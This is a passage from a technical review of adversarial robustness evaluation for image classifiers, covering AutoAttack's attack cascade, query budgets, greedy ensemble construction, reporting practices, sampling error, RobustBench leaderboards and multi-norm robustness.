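Suppose A, B and C in the example take 200, 1,800 and 5,000 queries per image. Running all three attacks on all five images takes 35,000 queries. In a cascade, A runs on all five images, B on the three on which A failed, and C on the remaining two, for a total of 16,400. The reverse order takes 32,600 because C runs on every image. The robust accuracy is 20% in each case. Order affects only the number of queries, provided that every attack starts from the original image and uses the same random numbers in any order.

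In a cascade, the later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones could not break, so their counts are a poor measure of their strength on the whole test set. To let users compare the attacks, AutoAttack's software has a second mode that runs every attack on all the images.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a cascade of four attacks with fixed settings:

| Order | Attack | Settings | Queries on an image that survives |
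|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Untargeted, one run of 100 iterations | About 200 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | Nine target classes, 100 iterations each | About 1,800 |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | Nine target classes, 100 iterations each | About 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | One run | 5,000 |

An image that survives all four takes about 9,700 queries, more than half of them in Square Attack. (The figure for FAB is an estimate from query counts that Melis and colleagues published in 2025.)

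Croce and Hein chose attacks that work in different ways. Auto-PGD looks for any error within the bound, FAB looks for the nearest one, and Square Attack uses no gradients. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that form is widely used and did best on models that make random choices. They used targeted FAB mainly to reduce computation. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target, so its computation does not grow with the number of classes. Excluding models for handwritten digits, they counted the targeted version as stronger on 29 of the 32 models where they compared the two. On digits the untargeted version was usually stronger, but Square Attack beat both.

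Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because the parameters of its attacks, such as Auto-PGD's momentum and the sizes of Square Attack's squares, stay the same for every model, dataset and norm.

*AutoAttack*, the software's documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020), describes two other versions. AutoAttack+ adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks and gives each untargeted gradient attack five restarts. The version for randomized models runs only the two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks and averages 20 gradients per step. It leaves out FAB because minimum-norm attacks work poorly on such models. Croce and Hein added an L1 version in March 2021 and, that September, automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable. An "AutoAttack" entry in a results table is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

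### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. They used the full test sets, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. Some papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of a point or two but could hardly explain one of ten points. For the remaining model, which its designers had attacked with 180 restarts of PGD, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one.

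Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on all the images:

| Attack | Models on which it beat the published result | Largest gap to the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 89 points |

Three of the four attacks each failed badly on at least one model that another attack in the ensemble attacked successfully. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable. The paper gives 70 points as Square Attack's largest gap from the best attack, but its additional results at ε = 0.02 include a model that Square Attack left at 88.55% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left at 0.01%.

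Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks in AutoAttack: some attacks fail almost completely on certain models, and attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. Their results support the first reason much more strongly. The ensemble beat its own best member by more than one percentage point on only five of the 49 models, and never by more than 2.2 points. On most models the difference was below 0.1. But the best member varied, so a tester who runs all four attacks does not have to guess which one will work. FAB was the best on five models and Square Attack on nine, eight of which were digit classifiers.

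Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was never the best attack in the ensemble, but it makes a good first stage because, at 200 queries per image, it removes many of the breakable images before the more compute-intensive attacks begin.

One CIFAR-10 model shows what each member can contribute. Xiao and colleagues had built a network whose outputs jump as the image changes, which makes its gradients a poor guide, and had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The model classifies 7,928 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. Under an L∞ bound of 0.031, the attacks gave:

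| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images broken, out of 7,928 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 39.99% | 3,929 |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 32.34% | 4,694 |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 0 |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 5,884 |
| Ensemble | 18.50% | 6,078 |

FAB broke no images. Square Attack did best, since it needs no gradients, but it missed 194 images that at least one of the Auto-PGD attacks broke. Those 194 images account for the difference between 20.44% and 18.50%. A black-box attack that beats both white-box attacks by so much is also a sign of gradient masking, which readers could not infer from the 18.50% alone.

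The standard suite showed that the defence was weak, but even that figure was much too high. Croce and Hein later gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 of the images, and robust accuracy fell to 8.0%.

The results for random models were similar. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original papers in all nine evaluations, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

### How much the later attacks add

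In 2025, Melis and colleagues measured what each stage of AutoAttack adds and how many queries it takes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, three of them adversarially trained and one with masked gradients. These are their results for one of the robust models and for the masked one, under L∞ with ε = 8/255. Success rates are shares of all 1,000 images, and queries are averages per image:

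| Attacks run | Robust model: success | Queries | Masked model: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| Adding targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| Adding targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Adding Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust model, the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, used 78% of the queries and broke no further images. They increased the running time from 556 to 2,449 seconds. On the other two robust models, the two attacks together raised the success rate by at most 0.1 points. On the masked model, Square Attack raised the success rate by 10.9 points.

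The last stages of the cascade use the most queries on robust models, where they are least likely to help. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack averaged 192 queries per image under L∞ on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. Each image that no attack broke took about 9,700 queries, so these images accounted for nearly all the queries on the second model. The number of queries is therefore almost proportional to the model's robust accuracy. The cascade saves about 98% of the queries on the first model, but only about 30% on the second.

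Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are not worth the extra computation on standard robust models without obfuscated gradients. Their measurements support this for CIFAR-10, but a tester usually doesn't know in advance whether a new defence obfuscates its gradients. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every dataset. In the 2020 evaluation, Square Attack was the strongest member on nearly all the digit classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. On one of them, robust accuracy was 87.99% under the full suite and 93.56% under the best gradient attack.

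A tester with limited compute could first run Square Attack on a random sample of the surviving images. On the masked model it broke nearly half of them, so a sample of 20 would almost certainly have included a success. If none of the 20 breaks, a large hidden weakness is unlikely, although at 95% confidence up to 14% of the survivors could still be breakable. Claiming a difference of one or two points would require running the attack on all the surviving images.

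Melis and colleagues also tested the effects of random starting points and averaging over transformations by switching each on and off. On the robust models, neither changed the full suite's success rate by more than about 0.2 points, and the changes went in both directions. The small effect of averaging is unsurprising, because averaging is meant for models that make random choices.

### Greedy allocation of queries

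AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a tester cannot choose a smaller version on the same principles when computation is limited, or use extra computation to get a better estimate of robustness. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed designing an ensemble by deciding how to divide a total of Q queries per image among a pool of attacks.

Trying every division of the budget would take too long, so they build the ensemble step by step:

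1. Run every attack in the pool on a set of training models, with up to 1,000 queries per run, and record the smallest perturbation found so far after every 10 queries.
2. Start with an allowance of zero for every attack.
3. Consider every possible increase in one attack's allowance, to a multiple of 100 queries. For each, calculate the gain in the ensemble's optimality, averaged over the training models, and divide it by the number of added queries.
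4. Make the increase with the highest ratio.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out or no increase helps.

Optimality is the score from AttackBench, which is 100% if the ensemble finds the smallest distance known for every image. If q is the current allocation and q′ is the allocation after raising attack a from qₐ to q̂ queries, the ratio in step 3 is

( optimality(q′) − optimality(q) ) / ( q̂ − qₐ )

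Suppose that raising attack A from 400 to 1,000 queries would add 1.2 points of optimality, and that giving a new attack B 200 queries would add 0.8. B comes first because it adds 0.4 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.2 for A. The gains then have to be recalculated, because B may already have found some of the perturbations for which A needed the extra queries.

The pool contained seven minimum-norm methods, including APGD-min, FMN and DDN. Scionis and colleagues added up to five random restarts and nine targeted runs for each method that supports them, each with its own query allowance. A restart could receive queries only if the basic run was already in the ensemble. They built ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries and extend the same evaluation later.

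Under L∞, the first 4,000 queries went to FMN (800), APGD-min on cross-entropy (800 including restarts) and APGD-min on DLR (2,400 including restarts). Under L2, they went to ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min. The L2 ensembles exclude DDN at every budget, although it had the highest average score of any single L2 attack in AttackBench. ALMA received the full 1,000 queries, although it had scored below 40% on one model there. The two studies used different models, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the choice makes sense because an attack with uneven results can still be useful if other attacks succeed where it fails, while a consistently strong one may find few adversarial examples that the others miss.

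Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them. The average optimality on the two sets never differed by as much as 0.4 points, so the allocations were not overly specialised to the training models. The table gives averages over the 13 test models, with the last column comparing the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack at the reference ε:

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy against AutoAttack's |
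|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.2 points higher |

The optimality scores probably underrate AutoAttack slightly, because straight lines join its ten measured points and overestimate the area wherever the true curve falls below them. The comparison at the reference ε does not have this problem.

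The clearest gain is under L2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 test models. The largest differences were on ImageNet, where one model's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. All the ImageNet models in the study were trained against L∞. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained against L2, the robust accuracies from the largest ensemble and AutoAttack were within 0.1 points of each other. AutoAttack thus seems weak under L2 mostly when the test norm differs from the training norm, and results for models trained against L2 are probably still sound.

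AutoAttack is slightly stronger under L∞ at the reference size. The 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models, and on one ImageNet model left robust accuracy at 33.1%, compared with 32.2% for AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised the ensembles for the whole curve, while AutoAttack concentrates on one ε. The ensemble may also be weaker because it includes few targeted runs. Targeted Auto-PGD is AutoAttack's most dependable member, but the greedy method allocated only 100 of the 12,000 queries to targeted runs under L∞.

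The budgets are not quite comparable with AutoAttack's query counts either. AutoAttack can drop an image after the first successful attack, but a minimum-norm ensemble has to continue because a later attack may find a smaller perturbation. On the ImageNet model whose accuracy it reduced to 20.3%, AutoAttack averaged 2,204 queries per image. With its fixed query budget, the ensemble gives the whole robustness-perturbation curve. The budgets exclude the runs on the 17 training models, but a tester who uses the published ensembles does not have to repeat those runs.

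A more serious limitation is that every attack in the pool is white-box and gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts, and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool, but that may not be enough. The greedy method adds an attack only if it improves results on the training models, and Square Attack improved nothing on the robust models that Melis and colleagues tested. The method could therefore leave Square Attack out unless some of the training models mask their gradients. A designer could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for a black-box attack, whatever its gain per query.

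### Earlier automatic methods

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, which applies the same greedy idea at a single ε. AutoAE repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations with the largest gain in success rate per added iteration. If the finished list contains the same attack twice, AutoAE removes the shorter run because it is redundant.

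At a fixed ε, each image counts only once, so an attack adds at least as many newly broken images to an ensemble as it would if the ensemble already included more attacks. Because of these diminishing returns, AutoAE's greedy selection is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach with the same total number of iterations. If the best possible ensemble broke 50% of the images, AutoAE's would break at least 31.6%. The guarantee holds for the model and images used to build the ensemble and does not extend to a new defence.

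In practice it did much better than the guarantee requires. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for L∞ and one for L2 from a pool with no black-box attacks, using older CIFAR-10 models and at most 1,000 iterations in total. They then tested the ensembles on 45 defences from RobustBench. On 29 of these, they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the best known figure. Most of the improvements were tiny, such as 66.53% instead of 66.58%, but one L2 model fell from 67.68% to 64.40%.

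They also built a separate ensemble for the leading L∞ model and report that it cut robust accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. This is hard to believe, because the ensemble consists of four familiar attacks with 664 iterations in all, and AutoAttack had left the same model at 66.58% after running closely related attacks for longer. A fault in the test, such as perturbations larger than ε, is a more likely explanation than a better division of iterations among the attacks.

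Composite Adversarial Attack, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, runs attacks in series. Each attack starts from the previous one's output instead of the original image, so the order affects the result as well as the computation required. Its search produces a set of sequences that trade off success and computation differently, and the user must choose one. AutoAE was at least as strong on 12 of the 13 defences for which both had results, even though Composite Adversarial Attack had built a new sequence for each defence.

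*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adaptive Auto Attack, which adapts a single PGD-type attack to the model during the test. Before each run, it moves the image so that the logits change in a chosen direction. The first run uses random directions, and later runs favour the directions that preceded successful attacks in the first. On one model, robust accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with adapted ones and 55.47% with deliberately reversed ones.

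The attack also drops images that seem too hard to break. Before each restart, it ranks the remaining images by loss and sets aside those with the lowest. It sets aside none at first, then increases the share by 10 percentage points each time. The rest get more iterations. This saves queries on images that will probably never break, in addition to those a cascade saves on images that are already broken.

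On 47 defences for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Adaptive Auto Attack always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. On one large CIFAR-10 network, it reduced robust accuracy to 65.78% with about 670 queries per image, while AutoAttack reduced it to 65.88% with about 6,400. More than half of that reduction in queries comes from omitting Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries on every surviving image. On three CIFAR-10 models where ordinary PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by about 18 to 30 points, Adaptive Auto Attack needed more than a third of AutoAttack's forward passes and about two thirds of its backward passes. The images it sets aside count as robust, although another kind of attack might break them.

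## Reporting results for each attack

An ensemble's robust accuracy is a single figure that is hard to check or interpret without each attack's results and a record of how it ran. Papers often leave these out. Maho and colleagues complain that no two papers give the same statistics for the same attack, model and images, and that few specify the parameters that affect an attack's strength.

### What a results table contains

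Suppose a tester attacks a CIFAR-10 classifier on the first 1,000 test images, under an L2 bound of 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and counts any wrong class as a success. A complete table could look like this:

| Attack | Settings | Still correct, of 1,000 | Robust accuracy | Success rate on the 800 first classified correctly | Most queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 800 | 80.0% | | 1 |
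| PGD on cross-entropy | 20 steps of 0.05, one random start | 540 | 54.0% | 32.5% | 40 |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine targets | 505 | 50.5% | 36.9% | 1,800 |
| Square Attack | One run | 610 | 61.0% | 23.8% | 5,000 |
| Worst case for each image | All three attacks | 500 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 6,840 |

The norm, ε, pixel scale, choice of images and software version apply to every row, so they belong in the caption. Croce and colleagues warn that even accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images can fluctuate slightly between versions of the same packages. AutoAttack's software prints the largest perturbation it produced and the lowest and highest pixel values, so a tester can check whether an attack left the permitted region.

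Calculating the last row requires the results for each image. Here PGD and Square Attack together broke five images that targeted Auto-PGD missed. Averaging the three robust accuracies would give 55.2%, which overstates robustness because an attacker needs only one attack to work on each image. DEEPSEC, an early benchmark, reported averages of this kind, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

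The number of queries indicates how hard the tester tried. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong (2020) plotted accuracy against both perturbation size and attack strength, running the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 for 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of iterations, the attack stopped too early.

### What the separate results reveal

An improvement measured under one attack can be smaller under a stronger one. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new training loss with TRADES on CIFAR-10. For one network, the new loss raised accuracy by 1.36 points (from 55.92% to 57.28%) under 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss, but by only 0.60 points (from 55.19% to 55.79%) under AutoAttack.

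The difference between two attacks also varies from model to model. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list the results of four ImageNet classifiers under both PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack, with ε = 4/255:

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
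| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

AutoAttack lowers the ResNet's accuracy by 4.3 points more than PGD does, but Swin-L's by only 1.6 points more. A table with only PGD results would therefore understate Swin-L's lead over the ResNet, showing 17.4 points instead of 20.1.

Two models can rank in opposite orders under white-box and black-box attacks. Maho and colleagues measured the perturbation size that halves a model's accuracy, once with a white-box attack and once with a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class. For an EfficientNet trained with the noisy student method, the size was 0.19 brightness levels under the white-box attack and 2.37 under the black-box attack. For a CSPResNeXt50, the sizes were 0.13 and 4.48. The EfficientNet was therefore slightly more robust to the white-box attack but much less robust to the black-box one. The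 black-box sizes are not safe limits for either model, because the white-box attack found errors much closer to the original images. They matter when attackers can only submit images and see the predicted class.

### Denominators of success rates

In the example with three attacks, the model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly before the attacks and 500 afterwards. The success rate is 500/1,000 = 50% if every misclassified image counts as a success, but 300/800 = 37.5% if only images first classified correctly are considered. Some papers might also divide the 300 newly misclassified images by all 1,000 and report 30%. A reader who compares 50% in one paper with 37.5% in another may therefore see a difference between attacks when only the calculation differs.

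Maho and colleagues divide by all images, so their success rate at a perturbation size of zero equals the model's ordinary error rate. AutoAttack's progress messages use another denominator, which shrinks from one attack to the next. In a demonstration on 50 images, the software reports that Auto-PGD on cross-entropy broke 19 out of 46 (41%) and that Auto-PGD on DLR then broke 1 out of 27 (4%). These rates can't be used to judge which attack is stronger, because the DLR attack was run only on the images that the cross-entropy attack had failed to break.

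The choice of denominator for the attack success rate can reverse a ranking. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, one entry combines two networks and correctly classifies 95.23% of unaltered images and 68.06% of attacked ones. A single WideResNet-70-16 scores 88.74% and 66.10%. Attacks succeed on 31.9% of all images for the combination and 33.9% for the single network, which makes the combination look more robust. The order reverses when the rate covers only images classified correctly before the attack, with 28.5% for the combination and 25.5% for the single network. Only this second rate reflects how the combination's lead in accuracy shrinks from 6.5 percentage points on unaltered images to 2.0 under attack.

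If a table gives both clean and robust accuracy, readers can calculate the attack success rate on correctly classified images as 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy).

### Sampling error

The test images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If the measured robust accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a measured rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a result of 50% on 1,000 images it runs from about 47% to 53%. Reducing the standard error to a quarter requires sixteen times as many images.

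The demonstration on 50 images ended with a robust accuracy of 52%, while the same model has 59.53% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The demonstration used fewer attacks, which should, if anything, have made its figure higher. But the standard error with 50 images is 7 points, so sampling error could explain the gap.

Samples of 1,000 images are common for ImageNet but can still give misleading results. Reznik and colleagues list a Swin-L model at 62.3% robust accuracy, but the same model scores 59.56% on RobustBench, which uses 5,000 images. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors. ConvNeXt-L also scored higher on the smaller sample, by 1.6 points, and both models scored about 0.8 points higher on the smaller sample's unaltered images. The smaller sample is therefore probably a little easier than average, so comparing Swin-L's 62.3% with another model's RobustBench score would favor Swin-L.

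Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacked images, 60 are classified correctly only by model A and 40 only by model B. A's accuracy is then two percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.0 point for the difference. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, and both accuracies were near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Calculating the smaller error requires both models' results for every image, which is a good reason to publish those results along with the table.

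Sampling error does not include differences between training runs. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* trained each network three times and reports standard deviations under AutoAttack of 0.23 points for TRADES and 0.06 for the new loss. The lead of 0.6 points is large compared with these, though three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Most leaderboard entries are single networks, so their scores are weaker evidence about the training method than about those particular networks.

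### RobustBench

RobustBench removes many of these differences by using AutoAttack at the same ε to test every model on a given leaderboard. Its maintainers run the attacks independently of the model's designers. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, although the maintainers may temporarily list a model without weights as unverified.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

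- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the pixel values. BPDA can attack these, but somebody has to adapt it to each defence.
- Models that make random choices. Averaging gradients is not always enough to attack these.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before they classify it. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

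The leaderboard's maintainers argue that the defences they exclude often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust, unless the defence comes with a proof. They concede that the exclusions can bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift them if a reliable standard test appears. For now, the rules exclude diffusion purifiers that use fresh noise for each image and the oscillatory network of Habibi and colleagues, which starts from random states.

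In spring 2026, these models led the three leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
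| | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

All of them come from papers published in 2023 or 2024, and in July 2026 Bunzel still found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. The average robust accuracy was 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models under L∞ and 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models. The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000, which is too little to show that either is more robust. The ranking reflects resources as well as ideas, since the top CIFAR-10 model was trained with 300 million synthetic images.

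RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy anyone has reported to the maintainers. RobustBench ranks models by the second figure and invites adaptive attacks, partly to keep designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. The two figures differ for 16 of the 98 entries, and by more than one percentage point for only four. The other 82 models may have equal figures only because nobody has tried stronger attacks on them.

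MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, accounts for two of the four large differences. Under AutoAttack, adding it to the leading network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced the figure to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the strongest known attack reduces it to 68.94%. Bunzel read only the AutoAttack column and therefore named MeanSparse the most robust model.

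AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule because AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of the network by Xiao and colleagues. The leaderboard also marks the result for a defence based on differential equations as potentially unreliable. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under examples transferred from the network on which its designers had built it. Neither MeanSparse model carries the mark, so its absence does not guarantee that AutoAttack's figure is close to the true robust accuracy.

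### Rankings at other perturbation sizes

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes (ε) to find out how much the rankings change. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places over the range. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Rankings change because the curves of robustness against ε can cross, as when one model starts out more robust but loses robustness faster as ε grows.

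These counts probably overstate the practical problem. At very small sizes the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and at very large ones nearly every model fails, so a few of the 1,000 test images can decide several places. At the ImageNet reference size, the top two models under L∞ score 53.9% and 53.8%, a difference of one image. Scionis and colleagues also show just one pair of models under L∞ whose order changes only above the reference size.

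Some of the changes under L2 are too large to dismiss in this way. A model trained against L1 perturbations has a robust accuracy of 62.2% at ε = 0.5, which ranks it 14th of 20, but it is one of the best three over the whole curve.

Other conclusions can depend on ε. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied defences that make it harder to reconstruct training images from a model. They found that a one-point drop in the reconstruction success rate came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial perturbations. Reporting only the smallest loss would make the defences seem to reduce robustness very little.

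Full curves can also save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new defence without running the remaining 8,000 queries, since more queries can only lower its curve. This is a sound screening rule, but it does not quite prove that the established defence is more robust, because that defence's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness.

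### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues summarise each curve in one number. For every image x, let d_f(x) be the smallest successful perturbation that their attack ensemble finds for model f. The defence frontier takes the largest of these distances over all the models in the pool:

D(x) = max_f d_f(x)

It describes an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real model does. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

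DOI(f) = (area under the curve of f) / (area under the curve of the frontier)

As the area under a curve equals the average distance, the index is simply the average of d_f(x) divided by the average of D(x). Take two models and four images:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average distance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.725 |
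| DOI | 69% | 83% | 100% |

B has the higher index, but at ε = 0.3 its robust accuracy is only 50%, compared with 75% for A, so an attacker limited to small perturbations would find B easier to attack.

The scores depend on which models are in the pool. If a model C with distances of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 is added, the frontier's average rises to 1.2, and the indices of A and B fall to 42% and 50%, although neither model has changed. Scionis and colleagues have therefore released a fixed reference pool. The pool doesn't affect the order of A and B, because both of their averages are divided by the frontier's average. When models are tested on the same images with the same attacks, comparing their average distances gives the same ranking, and the frontier only puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

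For CIFAR-10 under L2, the index and the accuracy at ε = 0.5 give noticeably different pictures. These are five of the 20 models:

| Norm used in training | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| L2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| L∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

The ranking by index hardly depends on the query budget. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The ranking does change with the norm. It also relies on attacks that all use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could score far too well.

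The index avoids choosing one ε by giving equal weight to every size up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, but that is also a choice, and not obviously a better one. The range can include clearly large perturbations, and a few images with very large distances can raise the average as much as many images with modest ones. Capping the range would help, but someone would have to choose the cap. Scionis and colleagues advise against relying on the area alone and recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. The model trained against L1 is a sensible choice if the concern is large L2 perturbations. For perturbations of 0.5 or less, its third place in the index is a poor reason to prefer it to the eighth-place model, which is nine points more accurate at 0.5.

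## Suites that span several kinds of perturbation

A model's rank can change completely with the norm. Scionis and colleagues ranked the same 20 CIFAR-10 models under four norms, using the Defense Optimality Index. The model ranked first under L∞ falls into the bottom half under the other three:

| Norm used in training | Rank under L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
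| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

At the reference sizes, the first model has a robust accuracy of 66.7% under L∞, 62.7% under L2 and only 7.8% under L1. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where three models trained only against L∞ rank among the top four of ten under every norm.

### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

An L1 bound of 12 allows an attack to change a dozen values in an image to black or white. Training with an L∞ bound of 8/255 never includes such changes, so robustness to L∞ perturbations may not transfer to L1 perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh proved the stronger result that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another.

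Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature, x₀, equals the class with high probability and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features is the class times a small number η, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that x₀ is right 95% of the time, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is also a good classifier. The two classifiers have these accuracies:

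| Classifier | No attack | L∞, ε = 0.04 | L1, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the others | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L1 attacker uses its whole budget to change x₀ from 1 to −1. The L∞ attacker can barely change x₀ but shifts all the weak features at once, which moves their sum by 400. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves 50%. They proved a nearly identical result for L∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts.

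Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable for real images, which are much more complex. In their experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, models trained against several kinds of perturbation were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models trained against each kind alone.

### Union and average

Union accuracy applies the ensemble's worst-case rule to norms instead of attacks: an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation in every norm. The attacker can therefore choose a different norm for each image. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies in the separate norms. Two models can have the same accuracy in every norm and still differ as much as these do on five images:

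| | Images that model A gets right | Images that model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| L2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| L∞ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
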